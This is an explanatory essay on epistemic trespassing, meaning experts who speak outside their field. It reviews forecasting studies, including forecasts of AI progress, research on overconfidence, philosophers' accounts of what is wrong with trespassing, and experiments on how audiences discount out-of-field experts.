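Being well informed about politics in general helped a good deal, but specializing in the region or topic in question added little. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) confirms that experts in their own field "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields". Some readers took this to mean that experts know nothing. Tetlock objects to the version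 in the Journal of Accountancy, which said the forecasts were no more accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was hard on the experts. Tetlock asked difficult questions and limited the possible answers, so nobody could give a foolish one, such as that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Specialists might have done better than everyone else on easier questions. Tetlock also told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining what might happen. Forecasting is only one of the things people want from experts, and it may be the one where specialists have the smallest advantage.

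Even in forecasting, specialists have an advantage on some subjects. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which national borders would change. By 2022, when the last forecasts could be scored, the specialists had beaten the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the samples were small and that they identified specialists crudely, by whether they had a postgraduate education in a relevant subject and a professional identity built around the topic. The result also depended on events that might easily have gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have removed it.

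### Forecasts about AI

Specialists had a greater advantage in forecasting AI than in Tetlock's political forecasts. A 2022 tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters have outstanding records at predicting world events but usually no special training in the subject at hand. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

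On four tests of AI ability, however, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar order in forecasts from the following years. Todd, who writes about the future of AI, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected AI systems to complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but the systems reached that point in April.

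The experts may have led on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in their own field, not because they knew more about it. Such optimism makes forecasts more accurate only when the technology advances quickly. The same 2022 tournament asked about green technology, which advanced more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

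Todd's comparison can't separate the two explanations, because nearly all the questions depended on the speed of AI progress, and anyone who expected it to be fast would have done well on most of them. Todd was also scoring a contest he had taken part in, although he reports his own misses. For example, he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, but says it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

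AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics had been much further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. The answer depended not only on AI but also on what it takes to solve a famous mathematical problem, which most of them had no particular reason to know.

### Whether experts notice

Experts who are less reliable outside their field could still compensate by being less confident there. Tetlock's results are discouraging, since Collins reports that expertise raised forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. But these forecasters were overconfident inside their field as well as outside it.

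In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stavroula Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people who think they know a subject can tell what they don't know about it. Participants rated their knowledge of personal finance, then said how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of which were invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their knowledge highly claimed to know more of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. Warning people that some terms were fake did not remove this link.

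The researchers tested whether feeling like an expert was the cause by giving some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz were more likely to say they had heard of places that don't exist.

The participants were ordinary people who rated their own knowledge differently, although this work is often cited as a finding about experts. Those who felt knowledgeable about a subject, such as biology, overclaimed about that subject in particular. The experiments therefore don't show that a chemist will overclaim about cancer. They do suggest how a chemist could do so without noticing, because an unfamiliar question can feel familiar if it seems to belong to chemistry.

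The Dunning-Kruger effect is a broader claim that people who are bad at something tend not to realize it. For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that recognizing a good answer takes the same skill as producing one.

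Critics point out that the same graph can appear even if weak students are no worse than strong ones at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because most people think they are a little above average. Students in the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points, while those in the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23.

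Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) used methods designed to avoid this problem on intelligence test results from 929 people and found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated two of the original tests with thousands of people and found support for a weaker version of Kruger and Dunning's explanation, in which low scorers are somewhat worse at telling whether an answer is right. It therefore seems reasonable to expect trespassers to have some extra difficulty spotting mistakes, but not to expect incompetence alone to make people confident. Unlike weak students, trespassers have succeeded at something else, and neither side in this dispute has tested how that affects confidence.

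### Where home expertise matters most

Expertise in a field matters most where its specialists are very accurate and rely on knowledge that outsiders lack. Specialists tend to become accurate when their subject is regular and they quickly learn whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on roughly these conditions in 2009. Chess players and anaesthetists meet them, and so do chemists on most questions about chemicals. Political forecasters mostly don't, because they wait years for an answer and the outcome may have depended on chance.

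Nuclear proliferation may be an exception within politics because it depends partly on technical facts about reactors and enriched uranium that only specialists know. History falls somewhere in between, because the historians who knew little about the American Revolution missed many facts but could still use much of their training. I expect the same of a statistician who moves from medical trials to trials of school reforms. Philosophers disagree about whether such shared skills can justify a confident opinion.

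The likelihood ratio shows how much a listener's discount for outsiders should depend on the type of field. For the imaginary adviser who was right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% elsewhere, the ratio fell from 9 to 1.5. In a subject where specialists are right 60% of the time and well-informed outsiders 58% (also invented figures), it falls only from 1.5 to about 1.4. A listener then has almost no reason to discount the outsider's forecast compared with the specialist's, but neither forecast should change the listener's mind very much.

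## What do philosophers say is wrong with it, and when is it permissible?

Experts also make mistakes within their own fields, as Tetlock's political specialists often did, so philosophers who object to trespassing have to explain what is wrong with it besides the errors. Some think the fault lies in the expert's reasoning, and others in how the expert treats an audience. They also disagree about how often an outsider has a good excuse.

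Suppose an epidemiologist's model predicts that an eight-week lockdown would prevent 10,000 deaths. An interviewer asks whether the lockdown is worthwhile, and the epidemiologist says it obviously is. The prediction about deaths belongs to epidemiology, but the answer also depends on lost wages and schooling, which economists and education researchers study, and on how much of either loss a society should accept to prevent a death. The question is hybridized, and the epidemiologist is an expert on only part of it.

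### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Ballantyne builds his argument around an expert who realizes what they are missing. If the epidemiologist thought about the interview on the way home, the reasoning would go like this:

1. I believe that the lockdown is worth its costs.
2. Economists have evidence and skills that bear on this, and I am at best a novice in economics.
3. So I reached my belief without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
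4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer this kind of question.
5. So I seem to have broken a norm of good judgement, and I have a reason to be less confident.

The epidemiologist has learned something about how they arrived at their belief, which philosophers call higher-order evidence, but nothing new about lockdowns. Similarly, someone who remembers being drunk when they added up a restaurant bill has a reason to doubt the total, even though it may be right.

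One reply is that nobody has to consult every source. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds nothing, the mechanic can sensibly stop. Ballantyne accepts this, but says the mechanic has reason to think the quick test is enough, whereas someone who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to think one field's methods are not enough.

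Whether he is right depends on the question. Palaeontologists and geneticists can both estimate when two species diverged, and either estimate may be good enough without the other. But nobody can work out whether a lockdown does more good than harm by studying only its benefits. Ballantyne's argument is convincing about the lockdown, but an expert accused of trespassing may well deny that the question needs the other field. When reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn's book on disgust ignored the scientific research, he replied that its main question belonged exclusively to philosophy.

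Ballantyne leaves open how much confidence a trespasser should give up. In the lockdown case, probability theory sets a limit. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the lockdown is worth its costs only if it prevents about as many deaths as the model predicts ($A$) and the costs are low enough for that many deaths to justify them ($B$). Then the epidemiologist's confidence in the lockdown should be no higher than

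$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose an epidemiologist is 90% sure of her estimate of the deaths but, as a novice in economics, should be only 60% sure of her estimate of the costs. She should then be at most 54% sure that a lockdown is worth it. Doing more epidemiology would hardly help, because even complete certainty about the deaths would raise the limit only to 60%.

Ballantyne thinks that trespassers should usually either acquire the missing expertise or stop being confident about the hybridized question. The philosopher Alfred Mele took the first option, which is harder. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, he learned enough of their work to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate. Ballantyne says that most philosophers and scientists interested in free will have not learned each other's fields in this way.

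Retreating to a narrower question is easier, but that question may also be hybridized. A philosopher could stop asking whether people are free and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. But the answer depends partly on what a law of nature is, a question for philosophers of science. The epidemiologist who retreats to predicting deaths has a similar problem, because the number depends on how many people will obey the rules.

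### Three defences

A trespasser need not become less confident if they have good reason to think they broke no norm. Ballantyne calls such a reason a defence. He considers three defences and thinks trespassers can rarely use any of them.

Experts could defend trespassing by arguing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology for this reason, though he admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. Experts could also argue that the other field's evidence can only support what they already believe, but the evidence in a live debate usually points in several directions. For example, economists might find that a lockdown costs less than an epidemiologist assumed, or much more.

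Researchers also dismiss other fields too easily. Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, says many philosophers from other specialisms have told him that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle about what knowledge is, was "a complete waste of time". A LessWrong post, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this defence convinces only people who already think the other field is worthless. A psychologist could use it to explain away religion or critical theory as bias and status-seeking. People probably do misuse the defence in this way, but Ballantyne requires more than a low opinion of the other field. The psychologist would need to hear from people who know both fields, or learn enough to judge personally, which would mean the psychologist was no longer trespassing.

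Another defence is that the expert's own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne replies that if the epidemiologist has conclusive evidence, they need to explain why publishing it has not ended the debate.

In the lockdown case, this defence works much better for the conclusion that the lockdown isn't worth it than for the conclusion that it is. If the epidemiologist could show that the lockdown would prevent no deaths or illness, perhaps because nearly everyone had already caught the virus, it would not be worth it, and economists' views on the costs would hardly matter. To show that it is worth it, the epidemiologist needs some idea of the costs, unless the death toll without a lockdown would be so enormous that no plausible cost could match it.

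Ballantyne expects that trespassers' most common defense will be that their skills carry over. Dawkins, for example, has suggested that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. The epidemiologist has a better case, since economists also fit statistical models to messy data. But even if the skills carry over, the epidemiologist lacks the evidence about costs.

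Trespassers also need a reason to think their skills have carried over, and psychologists have found that skills often fail to transfer between very different settings. The best reason would be a good track record in the other field, which trespassers usually don't have. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but claims to play bebop like Oscar Peterson, which listeners wouldn't believe until they heard the pianist play.

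General habits of good thinking are not enough either, because people need background knowledge to apply them. The epidemiologist may know to consider other explanations when unemployment rises during a lockdown. But without knowing much economics, they may not think of the right ones, such as a fall in orders from abroad. Ballantyne allows, though, that experts have a reason to expect success if they know that the two fields' problems have the same underlying structure.

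### Help from the other field

Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, so he suggests they never do it alone. Trying out an answer on a colleague from the other field can give an expert something like an easement, which is a legal right to cross someone else's land for a particular purpose. If an economist checks an epidemiologist's reasoning about costs and finds it sound, the epidemiologist's view becomes more reasonable, even though the epidemiologist still knows little economics.

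This depends on choosing the right economist. Ballantyne asks how trespassers can know that a colleague's views are representative, and what they should do if other well-qualified experts disagree with the colleague, but he leaves both questions open. If economists are divided over lockdowns, the epidemiologist can find one to support either answer. Consulting several who disagree would be safer. It might leave the epidemiologist without a confident answer, but that may be the right result.

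Collaborators can also trespass on each other's fields. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken, in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), argues that this can seriously hamper a joint project but does not always, and may even help it. The epidemiologist's naive question about an economic model could expose an assumption that the economists had stopped noticing. The economists can also correct the epidemiologist, which viewers at home cannot do.

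### Harm to the audience

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognize what they are missing. By his own account, Pauling appeared not to know he was in over his head, so the principle does not condemn the best-known trespasser of all. Joshua DiPaolo (2021), in *What’s wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a satisfactory account has to meet four requirements:

- It should explain what is wrong in the cases that made people interested in trespassing in the first place.
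- It should explain this even when the trespassers do not acknowledge that they are trespassing.
- The explanation should depend on the fact that expertise is involved.
- It should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

DiPaolo draws the first three from limitations he finds in Ballantyne's analysis, and he argues for the last one separately.

Ballantyne also thinks that trespassers' beliefs fall short of the standards for rational belief, whether or not the trespassers notice, so his account applies to Pauling. But a bus driver who reads two articles and becomes certain that lockdowns do more good than harm falls short of those standards too. The epidemiologist's remark on television seems worse, even if the two have equally poor evidence about the harm, and Ballantyne's account does not explain why.

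DiPaolo argues that trespassers misuse their authority as experts and disregard how easily it can mislead novices. The viewers cannot check an epidemiological model, so they have to trust someone, and they are right to trust an epidemiologist about infections. When the epidemiologist goes on to say that the lockdown does more good than harm, the viewers hear the same confident voice and see the same job title on the screen, so they cannot easily tell that the expertise covers only infections.

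On this account, how serious trespassing is depends on how much the audience could lose by believing the expert and how likely they are to do so. Cancer patients had a great deal to lose by believing Pauling. Tyson has said that majoring in philosophy "can really mess you up", but a student who believes him can still choose another subject and do well. An engineer who lectures the family about politics over dinner is even less worrying, because an engineering degree is unlikely to make the family believe a political opinion.

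Ballantyne recognizes these harms too, noting that trespassers lead bystanders into error and that real experts have to spend time and money correcting them. But his norm is about what an expert should believe, while DiPaolo's account is about what an expert does to other people, and an expert can go wrong in one way without the other. An epidemiologist who becomes certain about the lockdown but never mentions it hasn't neglected any novices, though Ballantyne would still object. One who is privately 54% sure but tells viewers that the answer is obvious follows Ballantyne's norm and still misleads them.

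### Saying that it is not one's field

If the harm comes from borrowed authority, experts may be able to prevent it by saying when they are speaking outside their field. Satta quotes a guideline from Gerken that when an expert speaks outside their field and the audience is likely to take the claim as expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, the expert should qualify it to make clear that it "does not amount to expert testimony".

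Under this guideline, the epidemiologist may still answer the interviewer. They could say that the lockdown would prevent about 10,000 deaths and that they personally think this makes it worthwhile, but that they have no expertise in judging whether it is worthwhile. They would not need to give this warning to friends who already know they are hearing an opinion.

The imaginary adviser who was less accurate outside their own field shows how useful a warning could be. A listener who could not tell whether the adviser was speaking within their field moved from 20% confidence in the claim to about 43%. If warned that the claim was outside the adviser's field, the listener would know to stop at 27%. If experts always gave such warnings, listeners could treat a claim without one as within the expert's field and move to 69%, so honest warnings would make experts more believable on their own subjects.

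However, experts can give a warning only if they notice that they need to. An epidemiologist may think of lockdowns as an epidemiological subject and so feel qualified to answer any question about them. Journalists could help by asking which parts of an answer come from the expert's own research. Satta argues that even an honest warning is not enough for expert witnesses in court.

### Neighbouring fields

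Ballantyne treats experts who cross into another field as suspect until they can justify doing so. The philosopher Jamie Watson thinks this is the wrong starting point, because competence comes in degrees and many fields overlap or sit inside one another. On Watson's view, experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that competence in their own field also makes them competent there. Watson compares them to farmers with adjoining land, who know each other and don't treat every visit as an intrusion.

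Watson describes a haematologist, or blood specialist, in charge of a patient's care. A cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist rejects the recommendation because transplant patients need adequate nutrition and this patient cannot absorb food properly. None of Ballantyne's three defences applies, because the haematologist does not claim that cancer medicine is irrelevant, that haematology settles the question or that a blood specialist's skills amount to a cancer specialist's. The decision still seems entirely reasonable.

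This kind of authority is limited. A hospital lawyer who helps to write the hospital's policies can speak with authority on how those policies define brain death, but would be trespassing if they recommended ventilator settings. The epidemiologist might object to an economic forecast that assumes people will go back to restaurants while infections are still rising. Epidemiologists know something about how people behave in epidemics, so the economist should take the objection seriously. But the epidemiologist has no such expertise on how missing a term of school affects a child's earnings in adulthood.

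Ballantyne could accept nearly all of this. He allows fields to be very narrow, so he could say that the haematologist had enough evidence and skill for this particular question and never trespassed. Watson also thinks much of Ballantyne's view is compatible with Watson's own. They disagree mainly about whether to begin by suspecting or welcoming experts from other fields. Watson supports welcoming them with studies in which teamwork reduced medical errors by about 20%, but those results fit Ballantyne's advice to work with people from the other field just as well. The studies are also little help in deciding how to treat an expert who speaks alone on television.

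Experts who work together may still fail to check each other's judgments properly. Watson, who also advises hospitals on ethics, reports that physicians asked for an independent second opinion too often just trust the colleague who gave the first.

It can also be hard to tell how far two fields overlap. Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist, published a fraudulent paper in 1998 that linked the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Watson thinks Wakefield's field probably overlaps somewhat with immunology, but still counts him as a clear trespasser because he spoke as if he were a research immunologist. The case is of limited help because the fraud would have been just as wrong in gastroenterology. An honest gastroenterologist with some knowledge of immunology would be a better test, but Watson's account gives novices less guidance about when to stop listening to someone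 like that.

### Knowing whom to take seriously

An epidemiologist could respond by studying the economics of lockdowns. After a year, they might have read the main papers and learned to assess them. Levy and Varley think trespassers can say they have the relevant evidence and skills more often than most philosophers have recognized, but they deny that this is enough to justify a confident opinion.

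They argue that such a trespasser still lacks a sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously and being careful about dissenting, not simply accepting what someone says. They call this sense the guardrails and think it consists largely of know-how that people acquire through long experience in a field.

Levy gives examples of how much scientists rely on one another even in their own field. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would become less confident in a hypothesis that seemed to conflict with it. Biologists also ignore whole lines of research because their colleagues have abandoned them. An outsider can easily learn that neuroscientists should listen to the physicists who develop brain scanners, but it takes expertise to know how much weight to give their views. The right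 habits of deference also differ from field to field, so an outsider cannot simply apply those of their own field.

An epidemiologist who has read economics for a year might find a well-written paper, with no obvious errors, which estimates that closing schools costs almost nothing. An economist might know that specialists stopped trusting the paper's method ten years ago, or that its result depends on a dataset with a notorious gap, but may never have written this down because all their colleagues already know it.

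This seems to me the most plausible explanation of why well-read outsiders still make mistakes, even when they are modest and work hard. But it also gives insiders a convenient reply to critics, because they can always tell a dissenting outsider that he doesn't understand whom to take seriously, and he will find it difficult to prove otherwise. The reply will usually be right if the field is healthy, but if the field has gone wrong, its members' habits of deference are part of the problem.

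### Fields without real expertise

Noah Smith's squatting objection, made on Noahpinion, is about fields that have gone wrong, where people keep their reputation as experts mainly by vouching for one another. One of his examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members, he says, spent decades building models that bore little resemblance to reality, won Nobel prizes, and gave very bad advice during and after the financial crisis. He also accuses string theorists of repeatedly promising that their theory would become testable.

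Ballantyne's account does allow for squatters. As an example of a field with nothing relevant to offer, he describes one whose researchers win acclaim by defending bizarre ideas and "are merely perceived as experts". An outsider who knows that a field is like this may ignore it, but Ballantyne advises outsiders who only suspect it to listen to the field's apparent experts, because they may reveal the outsiders' ignorance. That is good advice when the field is sound, but much less useful with squatters, because they will also say that the outsider has misunderstood.

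Smith's examples suggest that scholars in adjacent fields are a better source of help. He says that most of the effective criticism of string theory and freshwater economics came from such scholars, including Lee Smolin and Paul Krugman. These are Watson's neighbours, who know enough to recognize a bad argument but depend less on the approval of the people they criticize. Smith adds that their decision to take their case to the public was decisive. Economists had been debunking the freshwater models for years without dislodging the school.

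Squatters are hard to classify in philosophers' terms. They have not left their field, so they are not trespassers, but their audiences are just as vulnerable as those DiPaolo worries about. They resemble what Fuhrer and colleagues call pseudoexperts, people who cannot or will not properly do the job they claim to do. But a pseudoexpert, by that definition, takes the place of better-qualified people who are available. If squatters have filled an entire field, there may be nobody better qualified to consult.

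Smith also complains that Ballantyne considers excuses for trespassing but not its benefits. He cites a study by Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people less reluctant to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was significantly better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. This is a good reason to ask outsiders for ideas, but a novel idea may still be bad, so somebody has to test it. Ballantyne objects only to outsiders being confident about the answer, and the study gives no reason to think their confidence is justified.

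It isn't clear that any one field has authority over the whole question of the lockdown. An economist who tells the epidemiologist to stay out may know much more about the economic costs, but has no special authority on how many deaths the lockdown will prevent. Neither can settle by research how much lost schooling a society should accept to save a life. If every expert stayed silent because they lacked expertise in the other parts of the question, officials would have to decide with less information.

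*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields may have had a duty to respond to the coronavirus in ways that would have been irresponsible with vaccination. According to the paper, people outside a field meet their obligations on most scientific questions almost entirely by deferring to those inside it. Vaccination is a reasonable example because specialists have studied vaccines for decades and largely agree that they are safe. In early 2020, specialists had no comparable body of research on the new virus or on national lockdowns. An economist who knew what closing the schools would cost had good reason to say so publicly, even if epidemiologists objected, but could not tell from economics alone whether to close them.

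## Do audiences give less weight to experts outside their field?

Audiences usually give less weight to experts outside their field, if they know what that field is. In one experiment, people had much less trust in a professor who disputed a finding when the professor worked outside the relevant field. People still discount outsiders on politically charged subjects, but they then care more about whether the expert agrees with them. Researchers know much less about how people treat famous outsiders such as Pauling.

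To discount experts who speak outside their field, listeners need a rough idea of which experts know about which subjects. They also have to use that knowledge while an expert is talking, without being prompted to think about fields.

### Knowing who knows what

Children begin to learn who knows what before they start school. *Categorization Ability, but Not Theory of Mind, Contributes to Children's Developing Understanding* (Danovitch and Noles, 2014) reports that by the age of three, they would rather ask a car mechanic than a doctor how to fix a bicycle. In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal taught 32 three- and four-year-olds that one of two people was an expert on dogs. The children trusted the expert to teach them about dogs, but not about man-made objects.

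Danovitch and Noles gave 63 children aged three to five a harder test, using questions that Lutz and Keil had written in 2002. The children heard about an expert on eagles and an expert on bicycles, and said which one would know more about each of 24 other things. Eight questions were about something close to one expert's subject, such as how chickens lay eggs, and eight were about something more distant, such as how elevators go up and down. The last eight were related to one expert's subject only through underlying principles of biology or physics, such as what makes grass green.

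The children averaged 5.8 out of eight on the close questions, 5.2 on the more distant ones and 4.8 on the underlying principles, compared with about four for guessing. Children who were good at sorting pictures into categories did better, at least on the closer questions, but children who were good at understanding other people's beliefs and desires did not. The children may have reasoned that grass and eagles are alive and bicycles are not. Such reasoning can go wrong, as when one child matched the elevator with the eagle because they both "go up".

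The right answer in this test was that the eagle expert knows more about grass than the bicycle expert does, but both may know little about it. An adult who reasons in the same way could easily give an expert too much credit when there is nobody better to compare them with.

People can also sort knowledge in more than one sensible way. *Should You Ask a Fisherman or a Biologist?* (Danovitch and Keil, 2004) distinguishes sorting by common goals, by common topics and by common underlying principles, and children's preferences shift as they grow up. Pauling's claims about vitamin C could look like chemistry to someone who sorts by underlying principles, because a vitamin is a molecule. Someone who sorts by goals would see an attempt to cure patients and want to hear from a doctor.

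Adults can match experts to much less familiar subjects. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an example in WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists*. In an experiment that Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm of the University of Münster published in 2016, 98 undergraduates read texts adapted from articles in Nature and Science, on climate change or on physics topics such as X-rays. They judged which experts on a list, including a biologist, an economist and a physicist, might have contributed to each text.

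Bromme and Thomm checked the students' answers against a measure of how relevant each kind of expert was to each text. They calculated it by using Scopus, a publications database, to see which papers the original articles had cited and what subjects the journals covered. The students' judgements correlated strongly with this measure for every text, although most of them said they knew very little about the topics.

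Lombrozo points out that university students probably have a better grounding in science than most voters. She adds that both sides in a public controversy often have relevant experts, and that people who can pick the right expert when asked may not defer to that expert when they vote. The experiment also used whole disciplines, so it didn't test whether students would notice that a heart specialist talking about skin cancer was outside their field.

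### A professor from the wrong field

Psychologists at the University of Adelaide tested whether people use this knowledge when they read the news. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, one with 105 psychology students, one with 110 people of 22 nationalities recruited online, and one with 105 Australians, also recruited online.

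Each participant read 16 invented newspaper articles of about 50 words, with headlines based on real ones from Nature and Science. In each article, a scientist reported a finding, such as that moonlit nights lure northern black swifts above 4,000 metres. A second person then called the finding debatable without giving a reason.

This dissenter came from the relevant field in half of the articles and from a different field in the other half. For example, one professor was an evolutionary ecologist in some copies of an article and a microbiologist in others. The dissenter always had the same title as the original scientist, so a drop in trust could not be due to lower rank. The researchers showed each article equally often with each kind of dissenter.

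After every article, people rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the original scientist and how far they believed the finding. In the third experiment they also rated their trust in the dissenter. These were the averages:

| Rating | People | Dissenter from the right field | Dissenter from the wrong field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the original scientist | Students | 5.83 | 6.54 |
| | International group | 6.03 | 6.55 |
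| | Australians | 6.55 | 7.05 |
| Belief in the finding | Students | 5.54 | 6.19 |
| | International group | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| | Australians | 6.37 | 6.83 |
| Trust in the dissenter | Australians | 5.52 | 3.39 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that people discount out-of-field experts. Australian readers trusted a professor from the wrong field 2.13 points less, even though their only cue was a job title in a very short article. The effect on everything else was much smaller. Readers trusted the original scientist only half a point more when the critic was an outsider, and their belief in the finding rose by slightly less than that.

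The researchers also asked the Australians whether each dissenter had the right expertise to comment, and the Australians answered correctly for about 14 of the 16 articles on average. Most people therefore noticed when a dissenter lacked the right expertise, though the question itself may have made them think about fields more than an ordinary newspaper reader would.

In all three experiments, the dissenter's field affected trust in the original scientist only among people who were more scientifically literate. The researchers measured literacy in the first two with a short quiz that included questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and in the third with a test of scientific reasoning. But literacy clearly changed how the dissenter's field affected belief in only one of the three groups, the students. The experiments therefore don't show that only scientifically literate people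 discount outsiders.

None of the experiments included articles without a dissenter, so we don't know how much influence the outsiders still had. The Australians' belief in the findings averaged 6.37 after criticism from someone in the right field and 6.83 after criticism from someone in the wrong one. If it would have been 6.9 without criticism, the insider lowered it by 0.53 and the outsider by 0.07, so being in the wrong field removed 87% of the critic's influence. If it would have been 8, the insider lowered it by 1.63 and the outsider by 1.17, so being in the wrong field removed only 28%.

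For the same reason, the experiments can't establish van Antwerpen and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement can sway readers even when it comes from a questionable source. That may well be true, but showing it would require a comparison with readers who saw no disagreement.

The experiments also varied whether the dissenter had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that makes weight-loss pills. This influenced people less than the dissenter's field did. The Australians trusted a dissenter with a vested interest about one point less, but the vested interest made no clear difference to their trust in the original scientist or their belief in the finding. The students did take vested interests into account, perhaps because first-year psychology courses teach them how to evaluate research.

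### When the expert agrees with you

Van Antwerpen and colleagues deliberately chose findings that were unlikely to provoke strong feelings. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) compared neutral and political topics. Ballantyne is the philosopher who named epistemic trespassing.

In an initial survey, 208 American adults were asked what they would look for when deciding whether someone was an expert on abortion, homelessness, police brutality, nutrition, skincare or investing in stocks. They gave the highest ratings to qualities such as personal experience, intelligence and moral character, followed by formal qualifications, including a degree in the subject. They did not consider an expert's politics very relevant, though they gave it more weight on topics they thought were politicized.

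People don't always know what influences them, so the second study tested this directly. The researchers showed 498 people short biographies of invented experts on the same six topics. They varied seven features of each expert independently, including whether the degree was relevant, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. These were the effects of six of them on trust, in standard deviations:

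| Feature of the expert | Increase in trust |
|---|---|
| Long experience of researching the topic | 0.54 |
| A relevant degree | 0.53 |
| Citations and awards from peers | 0.41 |
| Personal experience of the topic | 0.16 |
| A degree from a famous university | 0.11 |
| A public following | 0.09 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread around their average. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.53 standard deviations means that the average expert with a relevant degree is trusted more than about 70% of experts without one. That is a substantial loss of trust for lacking the right training. A large public following hardly increased trust.

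There were exceptions on some topics. For an expert on stocks, being a self-made multimillionaire counted as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics. It makes some sense to consider wealth, but people can also get rich from stocks by luck.

The third study examined the effect of knowing an expert's opinion on a subject people care about. It involved 1,776 Americans, divided fairly evenly between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. Each read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. In one version, the researcher had a medical degree and had studied the topic since graduating. In the other, the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering, had spent ten years at a consulting company and had started researching abortion only three years before the book. Some people also learned which side the researcher took.

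People who didn't know the researcher's opinion rated their trust in the doctor at 4.92 out of 7 and in the engineer at 3.98, a discount of 0.94 points. But an engineer who agreed with them got 5.05, so agreement was enough to cancel the discount. A doctor who disagreed with them got 4.01, about the same as an engineer whose opinion they didn't know. Overall, agreement had more than twice as large an effect as qualifications. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights were about equally biased towards researchers on their own side.

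Even when people knew the researchers' opinions, they trusted the doctor more than the engineer, whether both agreed with them or both disagreed, but agreement affected their trust more than qualifications did. People with stronger moral convictions reacted more to a researcher's opinion, though they were no worse at telling a qualified researcher from an unqualified one.

The study probably overstates how much of the discount was due to the engineer's field, because the engineer also had less research experience. In the second study, experience and a relevant degree had almost equal effects, so perhaps only half of the 0.94 points came from having the wrong degree. It also isn't entirely clear that the engineer was still a trespasser after three years of research.

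Real trespassers may also be harder to recognize. Güngör and colleagues made their two researchers as different as possible, but acknowledge that people might consider a chemist "close enough" to medicine to comment on it. If so, audiences would have discounted Pauling less than the study's participants discounted the engineer.

It can be reasonable to trust experts less because they disagree with you. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that the expert is no better than a coin toss. The expert then endorses a claim that the listener thought only 10% likely to be true. A reliable expert would endorse such a claim 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), but someone tossing a coin would endorse it 50% of the time. The listener should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the expert is reliable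 from 50% to about 26%. If the listener had thought the claim 90% likely, the estimate should have risen to about 62%.

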